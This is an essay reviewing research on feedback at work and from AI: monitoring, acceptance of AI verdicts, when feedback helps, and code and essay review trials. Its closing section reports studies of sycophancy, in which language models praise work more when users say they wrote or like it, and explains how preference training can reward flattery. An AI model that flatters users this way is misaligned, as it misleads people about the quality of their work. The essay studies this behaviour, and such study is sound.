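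No published experiment seems to have tested whether people ask an AI for less feedback when their employer can read the logs. Chow and colleagues varied whether imagined AI use was on a worker's own computer or in a shared workspace, but they then measured willingness to approach colleagues, not the AI. The nearest evidence is Almog's field experiment, but it is about following AI advice rather than seeking feedback.

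In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to categorise images for a fixed $10. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would review their results, and 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told others that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the recommendation.

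Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their use of it was hidden, and in 26.2% when it was visible. Those whose use was visible were less accurate as a result (76.4%, compared with 79.1%). They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and they were no more skilled at choosing which recommendations to follow.

Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate the workers would be at the same task with the same AI, so the workers had nothing to gain by looking independent. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their good track record made no difference either. In a companion experiment, people followed AI advice less when others could see them do so, even though no money depended on what the others thought.

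Almog also found that the workers feared using AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. After the task, they chose whether their public review on Upwork should emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the review was also going to show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had some of the rehired workers rate others, with the raters' own pay depending on how accurate a partner would be. The raters still marked people down for using AI, and following three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

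These workers got the recommendation whether they wanted it or not, so the experiment doesn't show that visibility stops people from asking. But if the analyst's manager opens the log, he can read an early draft with a weak budget and her question about whether it is any good. Such a request admits doubt more plainly than changing an answer did in Almog's experiment, so the effect on asking could well be larger. It could also be smaller, because Almog's workers knew that someone would look at their figures, while most employees can assume that nobody will read most of what they type.

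How readily people ask depends on whether they believe someone might be watching. In the office-memo experiment, 15% of the students working alone in a cubicle still said someone was watching them. An employee who wrongly thinks her account is monitored will probably hold back as much as one whose account really is, and one who wrongly thinks it is private will probably ask freely.

A company could easily test this by giving all its staff the same chatbot, telling a random half that managers can read the conversations, and counting how often people in each half ask for an opinion of their own work. It would also need to find out how they use chatbots on their own devices, because an analyst who worries about managers reading her conversations may keep using the company account for spreadsheets but paste her proposal into a chatbot on her phone.

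## Do people accept a machine's verdict?

Research on whether people believe feedback still usually starts from a 1979 model by Daniel Ilgen, Cynthia Fisher and Susan Taylor, which describes several steps between hearing a comment and changing one's work. The recipient first has to perceive the feedback, which means noticing it and understanding it roughly as the giver meant it. She then accepts it if she believes it describes her performance accurately. If she accepts it, she may form an intention to respond, which she may or may not carry out.

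The source's expertise and trustworthiness mostly affect whether the analyst accepts the feedback. The source's power, meaning control over rewards and penalties, mostly affects what she does next. She may think her manager is wrong about the budget and still rewrite it because he decides her bonus.

An AI judge has some of these qualities but not others. Its expertise is broad but doesn't extend to this committee. It isn't competing with her for promotion, though it may flatter her (a later section covers how far its judgments deserve trust). It has no power over her unless her employer gives it some. The model therefore predicts that she will easily understand a private chatbot's comments but will act on them only if she believes them.

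### Better feedback, worse label

The experiment that best separates the quality of AI feedback from people's opinion of AI predates today's chatbots. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to feedback from an AI system or from human managers. The company also randomised what it told them about the source, so some employees thought the AI's feedback came from a manager, and others thought a manager's feedback came from the AI.

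Employees who received feedback from AI performed 12.9% better than those who received it from a manager. Employees who were told their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager, regardless of its actual source.

The AI's feedback was better because it pointed out more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. Labelling feedback as coming from an AI apparently did harm because employees who thought an AI was judging them trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to the AI. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than for the two main effects, since nobody randomised trust or worry.

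The analyst knows when she is using a chatbot, so both effects apply to her. If the effects multiply (1.129 × 0.946), employees who knew their feedback came from an AI would still be about 7% ahead of those who knew it came from a manager.

The label did less harm to employees who had been with the company longer. Tong and colleagues think these employees felt safer because of their relationships in the firm, and suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to newcomers. In the Amsterdam survey, by contrast, newcomers who feared looking incompetent turned to AI for help. But they chose to use it, and a newcomer whose employer has an AI assess her work has more reason to worry about her job.

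The company's staff did well-structured work, in which a system can compare what people did with a list of known mistakes. No such list exists for a project proposal, so the 12.9% is a poor guide to how useful a chatbot's comments on one would be. The 5.4% depends on what employees believed about AI in 2020 or earlier, and most people have used AI a good deal since then.

People still seem to worry about being replaced. In *The Double-Edged Sword of GenAI Feedback*, Zhang, Teuta and Tomeo surveyed 350 employed MBA students and linked feedback from generative AI to greater confidence and motivation, but also to feeling devalued by a tool that could have done their work itself.

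### Reactions to imagined feedback

Several newer experiments asked people to imagine receiving feedback. In *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace* (2024), German participants read that either a human supervisor or an AI had praised or criticised their work on an important task. The first study had 263 participants, about half of them students, and the second had 449, nearly all of them employed.

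In the second study, participants rated their acceptance of the AI's feedback at 3.9 out of 7 and of the supervisor's at 4.3. The first study found a similar gap, but it could have been due to chance. In both studies, the AI's feedback also motivated people less, by about half a point. The second study found a much bigger gap in willingness to ask the same source again, at 3.1 for the AI and 5.0 for the supervisor. People seem to object more to having an AI as their source of feedback than to a particular comment from it.

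Participants considered the AI no less competent than the supervisor, though the measure of competence was not very reliable. They found the AI less warm and less powerful. Social distance, which they rated by choosing among pictures of circles that overlapped to different degrees, best explained their lower acceptance of the AI's feedback. But they felt nearly as distant from the supervisor (5.7 out of 7, against 6.0 for the AI), which makes sense because he was imaginary too. The analyst might feel much closer to a manager she has known for years, or she might dislike him.

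In the first study, people accepted criticism slightly better from the AI than from the supervisor. This did not hold in the larger second study, where participants preferred the supervisor for both praise and criticism.

In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) examined feedback that a manager and an AI produce together. They gave 192 Hungarian employees the same extract from an imaginary performance review, which praised their punctuality and asked them to pay more attention to communication. They varied only the description of how the supervisor had produced it. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

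| How the supervisor produced the feedback | Willing to correct the mistake | Would go to the supervisor for help | Effect on the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it personally | 6.02 | 5.31 | 4.69 |
| Wrote it, then refined it with AI | 5.56 | 4.82 | 4.22 |
| Had AI write it, then reviewed it | 5.18 | 4.57 | 3.98 |
| Had AI write it and changed nothing | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.23 |

The feedback that the supervisor wrote and then refined with AI did not differ detectably from purely human feedback on any measure. Only 64% of participants correctly recalled how the supervisor had produced the feedback, and the differences were generally larger among those who did.

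The source of the feedback most affected how close people felt to the supervisor and how they expected the relationship to develop. They may have been reacting to a manager who didn't bother to write to them himself. That is a good reason to be annoyed with him, but it doesn't mean they thought the AI was wrong. The result applies well when the analyst asks her manager to read the proposal and he forwards a chatbot's comments, but much less when she consults a chatbot herself, since nobody has dismissed her request.

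### Shame and anger

Criticism can provoke different emotions depending on whether it comes from a manager or an AI. In *Shame or Anger?* (2026), 265 Chinese employees read about a worker who had fallen short of expectations and was told so by either a manager or an AI evaluation system. They rated on five-point scales how the worker would feel. They expected more shame after the manager's criticism (3.57, against 2.88 for the AI's) and more anger after the AI's (2.25, against 2.05 for the manager's).

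The paper gives nearly equal effect sizes for shame (0.78) and anger (0.76), but these figures appear to be the standard deviations by which the differences should have been divided. Dividing by them gives about 0.9 for shame, which is a large effect, and 0.27 for anger, which is a small one. Both anger ratings are also well below the middle of the scale, so most participants did not expect Chen Yu to be very angry with either judge.

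A second study surveyed 659 employees of nine Chinese companies. Those who received more criticism from managers reported more shame, and more effort to improve their skills and take on new projects. Those who received more criticism from AI reported more anger, and more effort to avoid demanding work. The link between AI criticism and anger was stronger among people who disliked algorithms. However, anger correlated with avoidance at .88, and shame with self-improvement at .86. Correlations this high suggest that people were answering very similar questions, or answering everything in the same way, so it is hard to say that the emotions led to the behavior.

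The workplace research left open whether criticism from an AI hurts people's egos less. The result for shame shows that people at least expect it to cause less shame. But these studies asked about Chen Yu's feelings or about employees' general experience. In *When humans and computers induce social stress through negative feedback* (Thuillard, Adams and colleagues, 2022), people were given a bad result on a real ability test, and it was stressful whether it came from a human or a computer.

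In their second experiment, 89 participants received a verdict through the same medium whether it supposedly came from a human or a computer. Earlier comparisons, including Kluger and Adler's, had changed the source and the medium together, so people judged by a human also had a human in front of them. With the medium held constant, participants considered the computer's verdict less fair than the human's. They did no worse on later tasks after criticism from either source.

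An unfair verdict may be easier to bear in private. If AX-300 marks Chen Yu down and he can't explain that a supplier was late, the mark stays on his record. The analyst can tell a chatbot about the late supplier and ask again, although if the verdict then changes, it may be only because the analyst objected.

### When the machine can overrule people

When a machine has authority, its verdict takes effect whether or not people accept it. Ostern, Thatcher and colleagues studied an early case in *When Bots Evaluate Humans* (MIS Quarterly, January 2026), which is described in University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026). In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that removed spam, profanity and deliberate falsehoods from articles. It caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, and it could undo a volunteer's work without anyone's approval.

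The researchers analysed weeks of public debate held while Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve the bot. Contributors who objected to its decisions couldn't argue with the bot, but they could go to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could go to the developers. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments, and its error rate fell over time.

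ClueBot was far less capable than a modern chatbot, and Wikipedia's volunteers are unusually free to argue with those in charge. An employee whose pay depends on an AI's score may keep quiet and do whatever raises the score, which her employer could easily mistake for acceptance.

### Rating a comment and using it

People who say they distrust AI feedback may still use it. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025), 273 trainee teachers in Germany each received one written comment on a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. Experts, fellow students and ChatGPT-4 had each written ten of the 30 comments, following the same instructions. Each trainee guessed who had written the comment, rated it and rewrote the goal.

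Participants recognised ChatGPT's comments 36% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected by chance. They rated comments they attributed to an AI 5.9 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 7.9 for those they attributed to an expert. Yet the comments ChatGPT had actually written scored 7.5, slightly above the experts' 7.2.

Trainees may have guessed that an AI wrote a comment because they disliked it, so their guesses alone don't show that believing an AI wrote a comment lowers its rating. But the paper cites an experiment by Mertens and colleagues in which teachers read AI-written comments with randomly assigned labels. The teachers found comments labelled as AI less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the comment labelled as a teacher's.

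When the trainees rewrote the learning goal, their beliefs about the author made no detectable difference. They adopted 52% of ChatGPT's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the students'. Only the quality of the comment, as coded by the researchers, predicted whether the trainees used a suggestion; their own ratings did not.

Trainees in the experiment were instructed to implement the suggestions and not their own ideas. They also had no reason to defend the learning goal, because it wasn't theirs. The experiment therefore shows that people can use advice they believe came from an AI when told to, but it didn't test whether they would choose to.

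*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised trial at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. About an hour after submitting a review of a paper, reviewers received comments pointing out vague criticism, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in the review. They knew that a language model had written the comments and could ignore them. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and reviewers revised about a quarter of them (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*).

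Chen and colleagues also surveyed 51 of the reviewers. Forty reported that they had intended to revise their review, and 29 had done so. Many of the intentions were probably weak, since reviewers' average rating of whether they considered revising was only 4.6 out of 7. The share who revised was about twice as high as in the trial, perhaps because people who had engaged with the comments were more willing to answer a survey about them.

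Reviewers' attitudes to AI had no detectable link with whether they considered revising, but more experienced reviewers revised less. This is compatible with the finding that long-serving financial staff reacted less badly to AI feedback. Seniority may make people less afraid of being replaced and also more confident that their first version was fine.

Reviewers who ignored the AI's comments mostly objected to their content. One found the advice redundant because they already gave authors plenty of concrete suggestions. Another thought the AI had misread the review, and one blamed laziness. Reviewers who did revise mostly added explanations or clarified their wording, and one described the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". The analyst might likewise let a chatbot tidy up her budget table but ignore its opinion on whether the project is worth funding.

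### Verdicts people ask for

Almost none of the people in these studies had asked for the feedback. Some would never have consulted an AI, and their reactions lower the average. Someone who pastes her proposal into a chatbot has already decided that its feedback is worth reading, so she will probably accept more of it. She can also ask it to explain a comment, which the ICLR reviewers could not do.

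Another difference is that the AI replaced the manager in most of the workplace experiments, and participants may have resented that. A private chatbot usually adds to whatever feedback the manager gives, and late at night a worker without one would get no feedback.

But people who choose to use AI don't necessarily believe it as much as they would a person. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a study by Henderson and colleagues in which about half of university students used AI for feedback. Students liked how accessible and clear it was, but thought their teachers had more expertise. A person can reasonably ask an AI first and still give its answer less weight. Some people also ask because they hope for praise, so they may not accept criticism even from a judge they chose.

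### When distrust helps

Distrust protects people if they distrust bad judges more than good ones. In these experiments, distrust depended mostly on who people thought had produced the feedback. The financial company's staff did worse when told that their feedback came from an AI, even though it was better than the managers' feedback. The trainee teachers rated comments lower when they thought an AI had written them, though they could barely tell which ones it had written. This kind of distrust leads people to waste good advice and does little to protect them from bad advice attributed to a human.

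Discounting a machine's comment does little good when the recipient can check it herself. If the chatbot points out that the analyst's costs stop after one year, she can look at the table whether or not she trusts the chatbot. Ignoring the comment would save her only a few seconds, and she could lose the grant.

The analyst can't check general praise in the same way, so she is right to be suspicious of it and should ask someone who has sat in the committee's meetings. At Wikipedia, contributors' suspicion even led to improvements in the tool that judged their work, because they could complain to people with the power to change it. But closing the chatbot's window in annoyance does nothing to improve the chatbot.

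Distrust is least useful when people apply it only to criticism. Participants in the German studies accepted criticism less readily than praise, whoever gave it. A chatbot's criticism is particularly easy to dismiss because the chatbot lacks information about the committee, but its praise of the proposal has the same limitation.

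## Does more feedback lead to better work?

The trainee teachers and conference reviewers who received AI comments often changed their work, but revising a draft doesn't always improve it. The evidence that feedback improves performance turned out to be much more mixed than psychologists had long assumed. A 1988 article called the idea "one of the most accepted principles in psychology".

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse. Small experiments sometimes give a negative result by chance, so the true share of harmful cases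 is probably lower. Chance doesn't explain all of the variation, though, because the results also depended on the kind of feedback and task. CEBMa's *REA Feedback Main Findings*, a review of the evidence for managers, also concludes that the effect varies considerably with the circumstances.

The belief in feedback lasted partly because people like getting it. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), trace the belief to an influential 1956 review by Robert Ammons, who treated this liking as evidence that feedback works. Ammons also passed over mixed results from a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. The device usually helped students learn but sometimes hindered them, as with Russian vocabulary. The analyst may likewise enjoy her sessions with a chatbot without writing better proposals.

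### Asking more often

Employees who seek a lot of feedback perform hardly any better than those who seek little. In a meta-analysis of 11 studies and 1,910 people, Anseel and colleagues found a correlation of only .07 between feedback seeking and job performance. The correlation also varied between workplaces. If the true values follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that the correlation is negative in roughly a third of workplaces.

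The figure for inquiry was a little higher, at .13, and the figure for monitoring was −.03. The meta-analysts treat this as a real difference, but the margins of error overlap slightly, and the figures come from only four studies of inquiry and two of monitoring. The results suggest that asking for feedback is more useful than watching for it, but they don't establish by how much.

These results are compatible with the average gain of .41. Kluger and DeNisi compared people who received feedback with people who received none, whereas nearly every employee receives some. The tenth question to a manager may add much less than the first. People also ask more after criticism, so the frequent askers probably include many who are struggling, which could hide a benefit of asking. Some managers also answer with a polite "looks fine", which doesn't help the employee improve.

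People who often sought feedback were also more satisfied with their jobs (.27) and much more active in building relationships at work (.53), so some of what they gained from asking may have had little to do with the quality of their work. A private chatbot makes asking easier, but asking more often does not by itself predict much improvement.

### Where feedback directs attention

Kluger and DeNisi explain the mixed results with a theory about attention. It builds on control theory, in which people act on gaps between their work and a standard. The analyst has many standards at once. She wants the costs to add up, she wants the proposal to succeed, and she wants to be a competent analyst. She can attend to only a few of these gaps at a time and works only on those. Feedback affects her work by changing which gaps she attends to.

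The theory arranges the possible objects of attention in three levels:

- **The details of the task.** "Your costs stop after one year" makes her think about how to fill in the table.
- **The task as a whole.** "The case isn't strong enough yet" makes her think about how much more work the proposal needs.
- **The self.** "You have a real gift for this" and "you obviously don't understand budgets" both make her think about what kind of analyst she is.

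According to the 1996 paper, feedback becomes less effective as it moves attention away from the task and toward the self. Kluger and DeNisi explain that thinking about oneself uses up attention the task needs and stirs up emotions that can get in the way. If a comment makes the analyst feel incompetent, she may also try to restore her confidence instead of improving this year's budget, for example by remembering last year's successful proposal.

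The theory accounts for an odd result in the meta-analysis. On average, news of success and news of failure had similar effects on performance, and feedback that contained praise or destructive criticism worked less well than feedback that contained neither. The theory can explain this because praise and destructive criticism both direct attention to the self.

Feedback also tends to help most with simple or familiar work. Attention to the self may even improve performance on a simple task, much as an audience can make people faster at something they do easily, but people can't spare that attention on a complex task. Kluger and DeNisi remark that the people who probably need feedback most benefit least. Someone writing a first project proposal is likely to be in that group.

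The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kluger and DeNisi mostly used the type of feedback people received to infer where their attention went, and the studies that used praise may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also admit that they can't say which features of a task make feedback on, for example, playing tennis work differently from feedback on managing a team.

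### What a chatbot's compliments might do

Suppose a chatbot gives the analyst six useful edits and opens with "This is excellent, and you're clearly a skilled writer." The theory predicts that she will improve the proposal less than if she had received only the edits, because the compliment takes up some of the attention they need. It doesn't predict that the compliment will make the proposal worse. Asking the chatbot to be brutal carries a similar risk if it responds with insults rather than corrections. So does telling her that her draft is better than most, since comparisons with other people make her think about her ranking rather than the budget.

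Criticism from an AI may leave people with more attention for the work than criticism from a manager. In the Chinese study that compared the two, people expected to feel less shame when the criticism came from an AI. But the financial company's staff worried about losing their jobs when they believed an AI was assessing them, and that worry also draws attention to themselves.

There is some evidence that even positive feedback from an AI can reduce people's effort and intrinsic motivation and make them rely more on AI. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) cites experiments by Kinch and by Spiliotopoulou and colleagues as evidence of these effects. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people who hear their work is good see no reason to keep improving it. An experiment could separate the two explanations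 by giving everyone the same verdict and the same edits, and adding a personal compliment for a random half.

Kluger and DeNisi advise giving feedback only with clear goals, because a comment tied to a goal keeps attention on the task. Without a clear goal, people may pursue a different one from the one the giver had in mind. The analyst can follow this advice by pasting in the committee's criteria and asking which ones the draft fails to meet. If she just asks "what do you think?", the chatbot has to guess what she is trying to achieve, and she may get a more elegant summary when she needed two more years of cost figures.

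### Looking for praise or looking for faults

The correlation of .07 may also combine two opposite effects. In *Toward a Goal Orientation–Based Feedback-Seeking Typology*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2017) pointed out that most research had not distinguished employees who want to know what they did badly from those who want to know what they did well. They asked staff at a machine tool company in China how much each person sought each kind of feedback. Three months later, supervisors rated these employees' job performance. The main analysis covered 176 employees.

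All the ratings used seven-point scales. Each extra point for seeking criticism was associated with a performance rating 0.12 points higher, and each extra point for seeking praise with a rating 0.13 points lower. The two habits correlated at .68, so people who did a lot of one usually did a lot of the other. For an employee who scored a point higher on both, the expected rating would barely change (0.12 − 0.13 = −0.01). This could explain why studies that combine the two find little relationship between feedback seeking and performance.

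The statistical adjustment that separates the two habits probably did not create their opposite signs, because the unadjusted correlations with performance were also opposite (.17 for seeking criticism and −.17 for seeking praise). When two habits overlap this much, adjustment can produce opposite signs even if neither habit matters. Employees who sought criticism also had a clearer idea of what their job required and felt better integrated into their group.

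Gong and colleagues also asked about feedback on other people. Employees who paid attention to their colleagues' successes got higher ratings (0.11 per point), while attention to colleagues' failures made no detectable difference. The analyst may therefore do better by reading last year's winning proposal than by collecting stories about losing ones.

It's less clear why seeking criticism should help. One explanation is that criticism shows people what to fix, while praise suggests nothing needs fixing. Another is that supervisors like employees who ask about their weaknesses and suspect those who ask for praise of being insecure or complacent. We can't tell from the study how much each explanation matters, because the supervisors who rated the employees could also have noticed which kind of feedback they asked for. The supervisors also rated performance only once, so perhaps people who were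 already doing badly went looking for reassurance.

If asking for criticism helps by showing people what to fix, the benefit should carry over to a private chatbot, but not if it helps by impressing the supervisor, who never sees the question. Either way, praise is easier to seek from a chatbot than from a manager. Asking a manager for it takes some tact and can easily go wrong, but the analyst can ask a chatbot whether her proposal is good as often as she likes, and a sycophantic one will keep telling her that it is.

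### Feedback that comes too often

Even useful feedback can come too often. In *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance*, Lam, DeRue and colleagues (2011) experimentally varied how often people received feedback on a task. Performance rose with more frequent feedback up to a point and then fell, and changes in effort partly explained this pattern. Their explanation, similar to Kluger and DeNisi's, is that frequent feedback can overwhelm people's limited mental resources.

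The analyst could easily pass that point with a chatbot, because she can ask for comments after every paragraph and each reply may contain ten suggestions. Unlike the people in the experiment, she controls how often feedback arrives, so she can stop when it becomes too much. But she may not know when to stop, because a chatbot will nearly always find something else to suggest, whereas her manager has limited time and will eventually tell her to send the draft.

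### AI comments on student essays

The best recent test of whether AI feedback improves work is *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at an American university. The students wrote a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant, and handed in a revision. For half the students, the teaching assistants wrote the comments themselves. For the other half, an AI system called FeedbackWriter suggested comments, which the teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore. The two halves swapped for the second assignment.

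Students whose assistants had AI suggestions wrote revised essays that were graded 0.50 standard deviations higher than other students', which Lu and colleagues compare to moving from the 50th percentile to the 70th. This is more impressive than Kluger and DeNisi's average of 0.41 because the other students also received feedback, from trained assistants who had the same marking criteria. Most earlier studies with good results for AI had compared it with no feedback, comments from novices, or comments written in advance.

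FeedbackWriter's suggestions mostly concerned the details of the task. For example, when a student discussed a change in taste only in terms of the market for oat milk, the system suggested asking how almond milk was related. It worked through the instructors' criteria one by one, looking for relevant sentences, judging whether the essay met the criterion, and drafting a comment. This focus on the task is close to what Kluger and DeNisi recommend. But Lu and colleagues didn't compare these comments with more personal ones, so the trial doesn't show that they worked by directing attention to the task. The assistants said the suggestions helped them spot mistakes they had missed.

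The gain was larger when assistants adopted more of the AI's criticisms and proposals. This may not be further evidence that the AI's comments were good, because the assistants chose which ones to adopt. They may have adopted more for drafts with obvious problems, which are also easier to improve.

AI support led to better revised essays, but the two groups did not differ detectably on a test they took after handing them in. Students who had written better revisions tended to score higher on the test, perhaps because they were better students. The test comes closest to measuring later unaided work, but it covered knowledge of economics, not whether students could improve another essay by themselves.

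The analyst shouldn't expect the same benefit from pasting her proposal into a chatbot, because an assistant checked every comment before a student saw it and the instructors had refined their criteria over several rounds. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students rejected more than 40% of an AI's comments on their academic writing but less than 20% of their instructors', without knowing the source of each comment. Without an assistant, the analyst has to decide for herself which comments to reject, and she may not know enough about the committee to do that well.

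### AI comments on reviewers' work

The trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR comes closer to direct use because the AI's comments went straight to reviewers. The researchers randomly selected reviews to receive comments and compared them with reviews that received none. Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews more informative than the originals. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions when the review had been selected to receive AI comments.

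Only about a quarter of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, so the gain of 80 words each averages out to roughly 20 words per reviewer who received comments. Those who revised were probably more conscientious, and some might have improved their reviews anyway. The longer discussions are better evidence that the comments had an effect, because that comparison includes reviewers who ignored them. But a discussion can also run longer because the reviewer is more argumentative, not more careful.

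The AI's comments dealt with vague criticisms, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks in the review, so they too kept attention mostly on the task. Reviewers also knew how to do the task, and Kluger and DeNisi would expect feedback to help most in that case. The trial did not measure whether reviewers later wrote clearer reviews without the comments.

### AI comments on code

Giving one person better feedback can create more work for another. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, anyone can propose a change to a public project by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainer decides whether to merge the change into the code. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests and suggests improvements, but the maintainer still makes the decision.

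Xu and colleagues followed 689 maintainers who started using the tool and 1,902 who didn't, from March 2024 to February 2026. They compared changes in each maintainer's work after adoption with changes over the same months among maintainers who had not yet adopted it. Adopters reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. This wasn't a randomised trial, and maintainers may have adopted the tool because they expected to be busy. Still, the result suggests that an AI reviewer doesn't simply reduce people's workload.

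Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the comparison group's level. Pull requests from bots, mostly simple programs that submit routine changes automatically, kept rising. People's pull requests also got smaller, each with about 14% less new code and a third fewer changed files. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors may have adapted to what the AI reviewer checks for. They may also have lost interest once the novelty wore off.

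The study doesn't directly measure whether the code got better. Xu and colleagues use merging as a rough substitute, since maintainers generally merge changes they consider good enough. At any given moment, a person's pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged than a pull request it had not reviewed. A bot's pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 21% less likely to be merged than one it had not reviewed. But the unreviewed pull requests in both comparisons came from people and bots together, and mostly from people, so some of that 21% may reflect how maintainers treat bots.

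The speed advantage also shrank as pull requests got larger, and in one case the AI's feedback seems to have added to the size. The pull request kept growing during a long exchange between a contributor and Copilot Reviewer. The maintainer finally advised breaking it into smaller pieces, complaining that "It seems to attempt to do everything at once." Each suggestion may have been sensible by itself, but nobody had asked whether the change needed it.

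Xu and colleagues' results are more informative about the person who makes the final decision than about contributors' own skills, since they did not measure how well contributors coded without the tool afterwards. If a chatbot helps everyone in the analyst's office finish proposals sooner, her manager will have more of them to read, and he will still be the only one who has attended the committee's meetings.

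## How candid and accurate are AI judgments of people's work?

In the essay and peer-review trials, the designers told the AI to look for faults. People who paste a draft into a chatbot and ask for its opinion usually don't give that instruction, so the chatbot's comments may be more favorable than the draft deserves.

People aren't perfectly candid either. They are often reluctant to pass on bad news, a tendency that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the MUM effect in 1970 (for keeping mum about undesirable messages). Similarly, managers tend to rate staff more highly than their work deserves, which is known as leniency. The analyst's manager has to keep working with her after he criticises her budget, and he may have to defend a low rating. A chatbot should therefore be compared with a manager who keeps some of his criticism to himself.

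There is little direct evidence on whether AI or a manager is kinder. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared how people and AI models answered requests for personal advice. The human answers endorsed what the person had done 39% of the time, and the 11 models did so 47% more often on average. But the humans were newspaper-style advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, who never had to face the person they were advising, so a manager might well have been gentler.

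Flattery also has different origins in people and machines. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe human flattery as deliberate and usually aimed at someone who can do the flatterer a favour. They trace AI flattery to the system's training and design. They also point out that human flattery often has an audience. If a manager praises a weak budget in a meeting, somebody may object. The privacy of a chatbot makes asking easier, but it also means nobody else is there to question the praise.

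### Why training can reward flattery

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, raters usually see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its replies highly.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. They had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but people also preferred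 truthful replies.

Agreeing with the user is often correct, though, and a preference for agreement then does no harm. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the user was right. Across three sets of human preferences, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

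When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training a chatbot on human approval therefore doesn't always teach it to flatter, but it can, depending on who is asked and what they are asked.

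Developers also use AI models to choose between replies, which can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small model on criteria for 20 such qualities and, separately, on criteria that rewarded the opposite of each. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases after the first kind of training and 36.9% after the second. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 qualities because these seemed likely to encourage flattery. Qualities picked at random had mixed effects.

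### The same text with a different author

A simple test of an AI's candour is to change who the user says wrote the work and see whether the AI's judgment changes. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on solutions to mathematics problems, arguments and poems. They repeated each request with an added sentence, such as "I wrote this" or "I did not write this", or a statement that the user liked or disliked the text. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. Comments on the same text were often more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it.

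Those assistants are long out of date, but Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They ran it once with the model's standard behaviour and once with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. The table shows how often the comments became more positive, excluding ties. A figure of 50% would mean the added sentence made no difference.

| Sentence added by the user | Standard model | Told to put accuracy first |
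|---|---|---|
| Says they really like the text | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| Says they wrote it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| Says they did not write it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| Says they really dislike it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Authorship affected the comments, but the user's opinion of the work affected them more. If the analyst says she is pleased with her draft, she will probably get a kinder reply than if she says only that she wrote it. Telling the AI to be accurate reduced the bias but did not remove it. These figures show how often the comments became warmer, not by how much, so a friendlier opening sentence counts the same as a reversed verdict.

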